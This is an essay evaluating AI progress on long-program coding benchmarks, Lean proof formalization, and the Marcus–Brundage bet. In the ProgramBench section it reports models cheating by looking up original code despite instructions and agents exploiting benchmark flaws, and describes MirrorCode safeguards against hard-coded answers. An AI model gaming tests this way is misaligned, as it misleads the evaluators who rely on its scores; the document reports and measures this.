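vluzko called "bug-free" silly and untestable. On Manifold the AI passes if its program has no more bugs than a human's version of the same program. The market's rules compare the AI to a consultant hired for a job of about 10,000 lines. A benchmark would count if it let both the AI and the human ask follow-up questions, run tests and submit more than once.

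This is close to the lenient reading and much easier to meet than Marcus's wording. If a human professional leaves ten bugs in 10,000 lines, the AI can leave ten too. But this test requires a human version to compare against, and the main benchmarks don't have one. They use an existing human-written program as the standard of correctness, so that program passes by definition.

### MirrorCode: rebuilding a program from its behaviour

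*MirrorCode* is the most encouraging evidence that AI can write long programs. Epoch AI developed the benchmark with METR, which measures how well AI can carry out long tasks on its own, and published it in June 2026. The AI has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing its code. It can run the original with any input, read the documentation and look at example tests. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original.

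The AI can check its work against some of the tests any number of times, but Epoch AI holds back 34% of them on average. Without these held-out tests, the AI could write a program that stores the right answer to every test in a table and returns it. Epoch AI also scores the new program on a separate system that doesn't contain the original, so the new program can't pass by secretly calling it. A task counts as solved only if the rebuilt program passes every test.

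One of the programs is gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one on a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch AI reasonably describes this result as near-perfect, but it is a failure under Epoch AI's own rule, and the code is not bug-free.

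At launch, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 32%, according to The Decoder. Every model tested could reliably rebuild small programs, but none could rebuild the largest. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

Epoch AI's current leaderboard uses only the 15 medium and large programs. The AI rebuilds each in two programming languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada, and gets three attempts at each version, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. The leaderboard's scores aren't comparable with those from the launch, which included the small, easy programs. Epoch AI does not consider the benchmark fully solved.

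The original programs are open source, so the models' training data probably included some of their code. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that AI rebuilt several programs it showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild others that it did seem to have memorised. Memorisation therefore isn't the main explanation for the results, but it may have improved them.

MirrorCode fits Marcus's criterion well in that many of the programs are long and the AI can't download libraries to do the work. The starting point doesn't fit, because the AI can run an existing program to find out anything about what its own code should do, which it couldn't always learn from a written description or a non-expert.

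### ProgramBench: a similar task, the opposite result

ProgramBench appeared in May 2026, a few weeks before MirrorCode's full release, and its results looked very bad for AI. It has 200 programs, including the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg, with a median length of 8,635 lines. As in MirrorCode, the AI gets the documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read.

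None of the nine models fully rebuilt any of the 200 programs. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs. It also led MirrorCode with 56%.

On 12 May, Lieret (2026) reported in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 had completed one of the 200 programs, raising the top score from zero to 0.5%. The model completed it at each of its two highest effort settings, writing it in C at one and in Python at the other.

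Early ProgramBench scores for Claude Fable 5 may reflect the ability of the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 more than Fable 5's own. Anthropic's safeguards sent some Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench.

By October, researchers were testing teams of agents on it. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), a lead agent assigned work to others, mostly using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Teams did better than single agents, especially on the easier programs, but cost three to seven times as much. The study reports average scores, not how many programs passed every test, so it doesn't show that teams can deliver finished programs.

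### Why the two results differ so much

Both benchmarks require a perfect score, but Opus 4.7 got 56% on one and 0% on the other, partly because of a difference in effort. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) points out that many coding benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, while one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600 and kept an AI working for 19 days. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program on ProgramBench, while its work on gotree cost about 66 times as much.

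ProgramBench gave agents six hours and 1,000 steps, and in 98.1% of runs they stopped on their own before reaching either limit, so early cutoffs don't explain the results. GPT-5.4 used a median of 17 commands. Higher spending didn't guarantee better results either, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost seven times as much to run as Opus 4.7 and did slightly worse.

The agents probably stopped early because they had no sign that their programs were wrong. A MirrorCode agent can run about two thirds of the tests and keep fixing its program until they pass. ProgramBench hides every test, so the agent has to come up with the unusual cases itself, try them on the original program and compare the results with its own program's. With a median of 770 tests per program, an agent will almost inevitably miss a few cases.

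The choice of programs matters too. People vetted the MirrorCode programs to make sure the tasks were fair. Yang and colleagues built their benchmark largely automatically and included enormous programs, the largest with 2.7 million lines. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 of their tasks and found no test of an undocumented command, but at least one program, the DNA tool seqtk, seems to have tests for two commands that its documentation leaves out.

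People also find it hard to copy a program exactly. Most programs have bugs, and a perfect copy has to reproduce them. One engineer who tried MirrorCode tasks by hand couldn't recall ever passing every test.

Samway and colleagues' experiments suggest that much of the difficulty in ProgramBench is in finding out what the program does. Extra agents were most useful for exploring the original program before anyone wrote code. A team that split only this planning work among its agents scored as well as one that split all the work, at half the cost. On another benchmark, which supplies the program's outline, extra agents were more useful for writing the code. Under Marcus's terms, the user explains what the program should do, so much of the exploration that ProgramBench requires would be unnecessary.

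Cheating is another reason to treat all of these scores with caution. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat, AI judges flagged the three stronger ones on 20–36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the original code. Blocking internet access helps but doesn't prevent all cheating. According to Snorkel AI (2026), a company that builds tests for AI, the ProgramBench team saw agents exploit flaws in the benchmark even when they were offline.

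The score of zero on ProgramBench is therefore weak evidence that AI can't write a long program, and the 56% on MirrorCode is weak evidence that it can write one from a description.

### Building a program from a written description

The test closest to Marcus's wording came in October 2026. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave agents an empty folder and a specification in ordinary language, with no program to copy and no internet access. The agent had up to four hours to write a complete program that would pass every hidden test. The 186 tasks include databases, web tools and scientific software in 11 programming languages.

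Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 67.7% of the tasks, averaged over four runs. Claude Fable 5 completed 65.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 61.2%. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, completed 22.6%. That is a large improvement within a year, but the best system would still deliver a faulty program about one time in three.

Most of the failures were due to the models rather than unfair tests. Ding and colleagues had an AI judge examine the failures in 744 attempts, and removing the tests it considered unfair would have changed only 16 results from fail to pass. The judge was Claude Opus 5, one of the models being assessed, so this is not a fully independent check.

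Memorization was a limited problem. Three Claude models each wrote code that overlapped heavily with the public original on 24 to 30 of the tasks. Two of the models did 5 and 10 percentage points better on those tasks than on the rest, and Fable 5 did no better.

The benchmark is easier than the criterion in some ways. The original programs have a median of 7,360 lines, so more than half are shorter than Marcus requires, and the models usually wrote less code than the originals contain. The specifications are also much more complete than what most customers write, because the engineers wrote each one, with AI help, to cover everything in the tests. A typical one has about 17,000 characters, or several pages of exact requirements.

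The tests are also much less thorough than ProgramBench's, with a median of 38 per program instead of 770. This makes a big difference when one failure is enough to fail the task:

| Chance of passing each test | Passes all 38 | Passes all 770 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 68% | 0.04% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 46% |
| 99.99% | 99.6% | 93% |

The table assumes that tests are independent, which they aren't, but it shows why the two benchmarks' headline scores can't be compared directly. It also shows that many of the programs that passed in E2E-SWE could easily contain bugs that 38 tests didn't find.

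### When the requirements keep changing

People who aren't programmers rarely know everything they want at the start. They see a first version, ask for changes, and expect the old features to keep working. Snorkel AI publishes results for a benchmark that imitates part of this process, with 36 problems divided into 196 stages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 16.33% of the stages by the strictest score and about 69% when only core behaviour counted. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 14.29% by the strictest score.

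These are poor results for some of the strongest models of 2026. They suggest that AI can usually get the main features working but often gets details wrong, or breaks something, as a program grows. The benchmark still uses prepared requirements rather than real customers, so it doesn't test whether the AI asks good questions. A score of 68% on E2E-SWE therefore doesn't show that a model would do nearly as well for the owner of the dental practice.

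### Three very large projects

Engineers have used AI on programs far longer than 10,000 lines. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude agents write a compiler that translates C code into processor instructions. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), he reports that the agents wrote about 100,000 lines for about $20,000, and that the compiler could build the Linux operating system's kernel.

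This was new code, but the agents had a lot of help. C has a detailed public standard and large collections of tests, and the agents could check their results against GCC, an established compiler. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the environment that kept the agents on track, which is expert work. The compiler passed about 99% of most test suites, so it still had bugs, and new features often broke old ones.

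The other two projects replaced software that already worked. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in another programming language. GitHub also used AI to rewrite the software behind its Copilot coding agent.

In both cases the old program could serve as a more exact specification than any customer's description. Even with that advantage, AI doesn't always succeed. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) tests whether models can rewrite working programs in another language, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best score at the end of October, 69.83%.

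Carlini's compiler is strong evidence that AI can produce and organise far more code than Marcus required. All three projects are much weaker evidence that the code is free of bugs, because new software can pass every existing test and still fail for users months later.

### A test with non-expert users

A judge could get much better evidence by testing the AI on about twenty programs that companies have recently finished and never published. Each should have more than 10,000 lines of human-written code. The AI would get the customer's original request and could ask the customer questions, but it couldn't see the finished program. Using existing projects avoids paying programmers to write new versions for comparison. If each version took ten weeks, twenty would take one programmer about four years. The AI's twenty attempts would cost around $5,000 in total at the price of the gotree attempt.

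Two teams of reviewers would then search both versions of each program for bugs, without knowing which version came from AI. Two teams are useful because their overlap gives an estimate of how many bugs neither has found. If the teams find *a* and *b* bugs, and *c* of them are the same, the estimated total is:

*N* = *a* × *b* / *c*

Suppose one team finds 12 bugs, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the teams have found 16 different bugs, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the same obvious bugs.

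The reviewers should count serious bugs separately, since one that loses a patient's appointment matters more than ten misaligned buttons. Customers should also use both versions for a few weeks, because a program can do exactly what they asked for and still be wrong if the AI never asked about something important.

### The verdict on the fourth criterion

At the end of 2025, AI did not meet this criterion on either reading. Claude Opus 4.6, released shortly afterwards, completed fewer than a quarter of the E2E-SWE tasks, even though most required fewer than 10,000 lines and had unusually complete specifications. A competent programmer with enough time would have been much more reliable.

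In December 2026, AI probably meets the criterion on the lenient reading, though the case is weaker than for novels. The best model in E2E-SWE wrote a program that passed every test about two times in three, on its first submission and within four hours. Human programmers also deliver code with bugs, and they would need far longer. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are newer than any of the models in that study. But the verdict depends on the "or" in Marcus's criterion, which lets AI work either from a written specification or with a non-expert user. The evidence is for written specifications, and the results on changing requirements give little reason to trust AI with a non-expert. The evidence also lacks a human comparison. If professional programmers passed 90% of the E2E-SWE tasks under similar conditions, AI should be judged to have failed the criterion.

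AI is still well short of meeting this criterion if it is read strictly. A system that fails one job in three isn't reliable, and the programs that succeed have passed only a few dozen tests, so they may still contain bugs.

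## Turning published proofs into machine-checkable form

Mathematicians write proofs for other mathematicians, so they leave out steps that an expert could fill in. To meet the fifth criterion, AI has to rewrite such published proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Marcus asked for "arbitrary proofs", so success on a few famous theorems isn't enough.

Researchers call this task autoformalization. AI made major progress in formal mathematics in 2026, but some of the best-known results differ slightly from what Marcus asked for.

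### How Lean checks a proof

All the projects below use the proof assistant Lean. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step of a proof follows from the definitions, earlier theorems or a few standard axioms. Writers can mark a gap with the word "sorry" and fill it later, but a finished proof must not contain any "sorry".

Lean users rarely start from nothing, because the shared library, Mathlib, contains many definitions and theorems. Participants in one workshop formalized the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers, and anyone can now build on what they added. Lean therefore becomes easier to use as more people use it, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

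A formal proof is usually much longer than the published original. Mathematicians call the ratio of their lengths the de Bruijn factor. A very large factor may be why so few proofs in theoretical computer science exist in Lean, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

### One textbook proof in Lean

Euclid proved that for every whole number *n* there is a larger prime. A textbook proof might start by multiplying all the whole numbers from 1 to *n* and adding 1. Some prime *p* divides the result. If *p* were *n* or less, it would also divide the product, so it would divide the difference between the two, which is 1. No prime divides 1, so *p* is larger than *n*.

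Mathlib already contains this theorem, but an AI that had to translate the proof would go through five stages:

1. State the theorem. In Lean this could be `theorem larger_prime (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p`. In words, for every natural number *n* there is a *p* that is larger than *n* and prime. The order matters: if *p* came before *n*, the statement would claim that a single prime is larger than every number.
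2. Find or build the definitions. Mathlib defines primes, divisibility and the product, written *n*!. If it lacked one of these, the AI would have to define it and prove its basic properties first.
3. Fill in the skipped steps. "Some prime divides the result" would be false if the result were 1, so the proof needs the fact that *n*! is at least 1. This holds even when *n* is 0, because 0! is 1 by convention, but the textbook never mentions that case.
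4. Compile. Lean checks the file and lists the errors. If the AI left out the fact in stage 3, Lean reports that nothing shows *n*! + 1 to be different from 1.
5. Repair. The AI adds the missing fact and compiles again, until there are no errors and no "sorry" is left.

The finished proof takes about ten lines. A research paper can contain dozens of results, many with far longer proofs and each dependent on others.

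*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave 230 advanced theorems and their textbook proofs to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model proved 163 of the theorems in Lean when it could compile and revise its work, but only 6 when it had to answer in a single attempt without tools.

### Finding, writing and translating proofs

Marcus asked for AI that can translate published proofs into machine-checkable form. News reports often confuse this achievement with two others, which are finding a proof that nobody knew and writing a new proof directly in Lean.

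Translating a published proof into Lean is easier than writing a new one in that the argument already exists, but harder in that the AI has to use the paper's definitions and prove exactly what the paper claims. An AI that writes its own proof can choose an approach that suits Mathlib and avoid anything awkward. Solving a famous problem in Lean therefore shows great skill with the language, but it doesn't show that the same AI can translate an unfamiliar paper full of unexplained notation.

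### Definitions that the library lacks

Mathlib covers only part of modern mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Just stating the conjecture formally took more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, which lacked the necessary definitions.

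Arnal and colleagues built their benchmark around this difficulty. They took 341 theorems from 24 advanced texts, mostly university course material, choosing ones that Mathlib doesn't directly cover. For each theorem, the AI received the proof in ordinary language and a formal statement written by a human expert, with a budget of up to $200. GPT-6 Astra proved 281 of the 341, or 82%. There were 59 that none of the nine tested models proved.

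In Astra's successful solutions, 94% of the proof code was supporting material rather than the proof of the theorem, and 73% of the solutions introduced new definitions. The branch of mathematics made little difference. Second and third attempts rarely helped. Two of the other models tried 72 of the theorems three times each, and each model got the same result all three times on 69 of them.

The gap in the library is shrinking quickly. In November 2026 the company Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on the foundations of algebraic geometry. The Lean version has some 16 million lines, according to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, and anyone translating a new paper in that field can import its definitions. But experts have checked Mathlib's definitions by hand over many years, and nobody could have checked 16 million lines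 that way in a few weeks.

### Whether the formal statement matches the paper

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the one in the paper. Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version looks right, and Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

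Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would discover that mistake, since no proof of a false statement will compile. A true statement that is weaker than the paper's is more dangerous, because its proof will compile. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to Buzzard, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In one case the paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, while the Lean code proves only one of its corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the code compiled could easily think it verified the main theorem.

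Checking the statement can itself be a big job. In October 2026 Axiom released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He considers the successful proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is sensible, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, but a successful proof does not rule out a definition that makes the theorem too easy.

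Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, warns of "semantic debt", which builds up when people reuse definitions whose meaning nobody has checked. Guu worked on connecting two large formal libraries and concluded that nothing can replace the judgement of expert mathematicians.

### From Gauss to the Riemann hypothesis

The largest projects give a good idea of how quickly AI improved:

| Project | What AI did | Lines of Lean | Time | Human role |
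|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem, September 2025 | Translated | About 25,000 | 3 weeks | Wrote a detailed outline |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September 2026 | Translated | 13.4 million | 11 days | Limited |
| Finite simple groups, October 2026 | Translated, with repairs | 43.1 million | 24 days | Directed dozens of agents |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Found and wrote | 17 million, then 76,000 | – | Guided the approach |

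The first project used Gauss, a system from the company Math Inc. that relied on mathematicians to break the proof into small steps. Harmonic's Aristotle, the other prominent system of 2025, solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote its solutions in Lean. Axiom's AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam, a competition for university students, according to a list of milestones published by Lean. Both results involved new proofs of short problems, so neither is much evidence of how well AI can translate papers.

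In February 2026 Math Inc. used AI to formalize results by Maryna Viazovska on the densest way to pack spheres in higher dimensions, which a team of mathematicians was already working to formalize. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team tried to clean up the AI's code for eight dimensions and found it better to throw it away. That is a serious complaint about the code's usefulness, but it doesn't count against AI in the bet, because Marcus asked only for a form that a computer can verify.

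The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is much stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked "largely autonomously" and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. It followed a 1995 account of the original proof and the research that account depends on. Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize a more modern proof, compiled the code and confirmed in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that it checks out. The result showed that AI could formalize thousands of pages of hard, published mathematics in under two weeks, though mathematicians learned almost nothing new about the theorem, which Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of.

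The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that their solutions can break down in finite time, along with a version in Lean that a computer can check. According to AGI Society, an internal model found the proof and GPT-6 Astra formalized it. This was also translation, but of another OpenAI model's argument rather than one from the literature. Avigad and colleagues describe the ordinary-language proof as mostly incomprehensible, so people believe the result mainly because of the Lean version. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof for the harder case with no outside force acting on the fluid, also with a machine-checkable version, according to the mathematician Terence Tao.

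The classification of finite simple groups is the largest proof translated into machine-checkable form so far. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Formalizing it involved much more human help than the Fermat project did. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors.

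On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compile and use only Lean's standard axioms.

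Five days later Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the shorter version proves the same five theorems and passed every check. The line counts in the table therefore reflect how AI agents write at least as much as they reflect how hard the mathematics is.

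This is the greatest of these achievements, but it is less relevant to the bet than the Fermat project, because the AI was proving something new and didn't have to write the statement. Humans had already added a formal version of the hypothesis to Mathlib, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes. The proof still required some translation. It uses published results but depends only on Mathlib, so its code has to prove any of those results that Mathlib lacks.

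### When the published proof is wrong or unclear

Some published proofs contain mistakes, and many leave the reader to guess exactly what the author meant. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that translates papers into Lean and consults the author along the way. Its developers tried it on three of their own papers. In one, on the effects of treatments in extreme events, five of the seven results didn't hold as printed. The system found a case where the paper's main formula gives 3/2 but the correct value is 3/4. In another, 15 of the 29 results needed some revision.

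The system also had to resolve 94 ambiguous points in the first paper. A false theorem can usually be fixed in several ways. The smallest change may give up the part the author cared about most, and an AI working from the literature usually can't check with the author.

The same problem arose on a larger scale in the classification project. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where its agents had to depart from the published record, as well as many typographical errors and missing assumptions. It had to prove one theorem with a different argument from the published one. When a published proof is faulty, a judge should count the AI's attempt as a success if it identifies and explains the fault and proves a repaired version. Adding an undisclosed assumption that makes the theorem easier should count as a failure.

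A harder question is how closely a translation has to follow a correct proof. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of Claude's code with the papers behind it. The code followed the same overall strategy but proved some intermediate results only for the special cases it needed. None of the differences Asher investigated was a mathematical error. This seems close enough for Marcus's purposes. A completely different proof of the same theorem would not be, because it wouldn't show whether the published argument works.

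### Tests on less famous papers

Famous theorems are a poor sample of the mathematical literature. Mathematicians have spent decades explaining and correcting the proofs of these theorems, while most papers have had only a handful of readers. The companies also chose which theorems to attempt.

Other collections have a similar weakness. On Prove2Me, a platform where people's AI agents work together to formalize papers and textbooks, users had completed 101 of 128 projects by September 2026, according to Prove2Me's *Scaling Math Formalization*. Users propose the projects, so this isn't a success rate for arbitrary papers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) includes ArXivLean, a test in which models try to prove theorems from recent papers using Lean. Scores were still low in May 2026, but the test measures how well models write proofs rather than how well they translate existing ones.

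*MerLean* (February 2026), an early example of translating whole papers, reports that its system turned three quantum computing papers into more than 41,000 lines of Lean without human intervention. These papers rely mainly on linear algebra and functional analysis, which Mathlib covers well.

The closest match to Marcus's criterion is *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, November 2026), which translated 20 research papers on mathematical optimization, from 5 to 43 pages long. The system reads each PDF and works out which results depend on which others. One agent then writes each formal statement, another compares it with the paper, and a third repairs any mismatch. Further agents plan and write the proofs. The system used an average of about 111 million tokens per paper.

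All 20 translations compiled with no gaps. Four optimization experts then compared the formal statements with the papers, with two experts checking each paper. About 95% of the statements were faithful, but only 13 of the 20 translations were faithful throughout. In the worst translation, a quarter of the statements didn't match the paper. One kind of mistake, which Lean can't detect, was to assume a key fact that should have been proved.

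The papers contain about 25 statements each, so with 95% of statements correct, only about three papers in ten would have no mistakes if the mistakes fell at random. The actual share was 65% because mistakes clustered in a few papers. A company could truthfully advertise the 95%, but a judge who requires whole papers to be correct should use the 65%.

That rate probably overstates how well the system would do on arbitrary papers. All 20 came from one area and were not a random sample, and Bai and colleagues had first built a supporting library from a standard textbook in the field. But the system ran on GPT-5.6-Terra, which is one generation older than GPT-6 Astra. A newer model might well do better at matching the paper, although nobody has published such a test.

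### The Litt–Davis test: twenty papers out of twenty

The 2027 bet between Marcus and Brundage includes almost the same task. The AI gets 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and must translate all of them correctly. Marcus and Brundage adopted this test after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about how the task was set up and discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had originally framed it.

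The papers may rely only on theorems and definitions that are already in formal libraries, or that the AI can trace back to such libraries by reading at most *N* extra pages. This makes the task fairer, because the AI doesn't have to rebuild a whole field to translate one paper. But Marcus and Brundage left *N* "TBA", and its value could decide the outcome. If *N* were 0, the judges could avoid most of the theorems whose proofs AI still can't translate, while an *N* of 1,000 would exclude very few papers.

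They also need to say which libraries count. If Axiom's version of the Stacks Project counts, many more algebraic geometry papers become eligible. Counting it would be reasonable once experts have checked the definitions a given paper uses.

The pass mark is severe. If the AI translates each paper correctly with probability *p*, and the papers are independent, its chance of passing is *p*²⁰:

| Success rate per paper | Chance of 20 out of 20 |
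|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

An AI that succeeds on 95% of papers would fail the test nearly two-thirds of the time. An AI with the 65% success rate of Bai and colleagues' system would pass about once in 5,500 tries. To have an even chance of passing, an AI needs a success rate of about 96.6% per paper.

As with Barnett's twenty dishes, a perfect score is evidence only that the failure rate is below about 14%, or one paper in seven. The test is hard even for a good system to pass, but passing it doesn't show that the system is reliable.

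A test of 100 papers that allowed at most one failure would work better. An AI with a 99% success rate would pass 74% of the time, a little less often than on the original test. An AI with a 95% success rate would pass only 4% of the time, compared with 36% on the original. Most of the extra work would be human, since two experts per paper means 200 careful readings.

Mistakes in the papers make a perfect score even harder. If one paper in ten contained a real error or an ambiguity that only its author could resolve, 88% of random samples of 20 would include at least one such paper. The judges should therefore decide in advance how to score a repaired theorem. They could also replace any paper whose meaning two experts can't agree on.

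### The verdict on the fifth criterion

At the end of 2025, AI did not meet this criterion on either reading. Gauss had translated one difficult proof, but only after mathematicians had divided it into small steps. Aristotle and AxiomProver were very good at competition problems, which are short and don't require translating a proof from a paper.

In December 2026, AI very probably meets the criterion on the lenient reading, and the evidence is more direct than it is for films, novels or code. Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem largely on its own, and a system with an older model translated 13 out of 20 ordinary papers with no unfaithful statements. Translating a paper by hand can take an expert weeks, and experts also misstate things, though nobody has measured how often. If skilled people got 19 papers in 20 entirely right, the lenient verdict would depend on whether newer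 models could match that rate.

AI has not met the criterion on the strict reading. The formal versions of seven of the 20 optimization papers contained at least one statement that didn't match the original, even with a library prepared for them, and every model failed on 59 of the theorems chosen by Arnal and colleagues. Nobody has reported a perfect score on the Litt–Davis test. If GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 achieved one, AI would have a good claim to having completed this task in the 2027 bet. But that wouldn't show that AI can translate arbitrary proofs, because the test excludes papers that depend on too much unformalized mathematics.

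## The 2027 bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage

Two and a half years after his letter to Musk, Marcus found an opponent in Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there, most recently as its Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. On 30 December 2024 they published a bet on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

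A panel of judges with broad discretion decides the bet. They may consult anyone and can take months, so the result might not come until well into 2028. A task counts if AI could do it at modest cost, which the two men put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. It can count even if nobody has used AI to do it yet, because some of the tasks have little commercial value. Some tailoring to each task is fine, since people who write Oscar-calibre screenplays have also seen films first, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count.

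### The odds

Let *p* be Brundage's chance of winning. He breaks even when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

2,000 × *p* = 20,000 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 10/11 ≈ 0.909

Brundage therefore needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. In early 2025, forecasters gave him a 17% chance, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

The two men later added a note explaining that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and don't imply that Marcus lacked it. The arithmetic supports this, since anyone who thought Marcus had more than a 9% chance of winning would want his side of the bet. We can therefore infer almost nothing about what Marcus believed from his acceptance.

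Both also pledged to donate their own stakes whoever wins, so charities will get $22,000 and the winner will choose which ones. The chance of winning that Brundage needs to break even is unchanged, because he could have given $20,000 to his favourite charity without any bet, and now he directs either $22,000 or nothing. That chance would be lower if he also saw some value in the charity Marcus picked.

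### From five tasks to ten

Marcus and Brundage took the tasks from two earlier essays by Marcus. They describe four of them as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work, and four as the limit of what the most proficient humans can do. The table assigns the tasks to these groups in the order Marcus and Brundage list them.

| Task | Expected of | Compared with the 2022 criteria |
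|---|---|---|
| Follow a new mainstream film | Ordinary adults | Stiffer: plot twists, when to laugh, no spoilers, nothing invented |
| Answer questions about new mainstream novels | Ordinary adults | Similar, but without reading reviews |
| Write brief biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Ordinary adults | New |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Ordinary adults | New |
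| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Experts | New |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Experts | Same wording |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | The most proficient | New |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The most proficient | New |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | The most proficient | New |
| Translate published proofs into checkable form | The most proficient | Softened to a test on 20 papers |

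Marcus and Brundage dropped only one of the five 2022 tasks, cooking. They didn't want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Dropping it helped Brundage, because AI is further behind on cooking than on any other 2022 task.

The word "mainstream" also helps Brundage, because an examiner can't choose an experimental novel that critics still argue about. But a later amendment requires biographies and obituaries as long and as good as those in the *New York Times*, which is much more than one would expect of an ordinary adult.

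### What eight out of ten requires

Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. Even if AI manages all six of the tasks for ordinary adults and experts, it must complete two of the remaining four. One of those is the proof task, so AI must also produce at least one of the other three: a prize-level book, a prize-level screenplay or a major scientific discovery.

If an AI managed only one of those three, it would have to pass all seven other tasks, including writing bug-free code, knowing when to laugh at a film and translating 20 papers out of 20. If it managed two of the three, it could fail one of the other seven.

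Suppose, using made-up numbers, that AI has a 95% chance on each of those seven tasks and a 50% chance on each of the three hardest creative and scientific ones. If the results are independent, AI succeeds at eight or more about 74% of the time, well short of the 91% that Brundage needs. The results won't be independent, since a strict panel would probably be strict about everything, but anyone who takes Brundage's side at these odds has to be optimistic about novels, screenplays or discoveries, not only about the tasks that AI companies work on most.

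### Biographies and legal briefs

In September 2026, Marcus gave examples of what smart people can usually do and machines still struggle with, starting with not making things up. Three of the ten tasks explicitly forbid making things up: the film summary, the biographies and the legal briefs.

Even a low error rate per fact can leave many long texts with at least one error. Suppose an obituary contains 60 checkable facts. If the AI gets each one right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, only 55% of its obituaries will be free of errors. At 99.9% per fact, 94% will be. The budget allows for a second agent that compares every sentence with a source before publication. If that agent caught nine in ten errors, it would raise the share of error-free obituaries from 55% to 94%.

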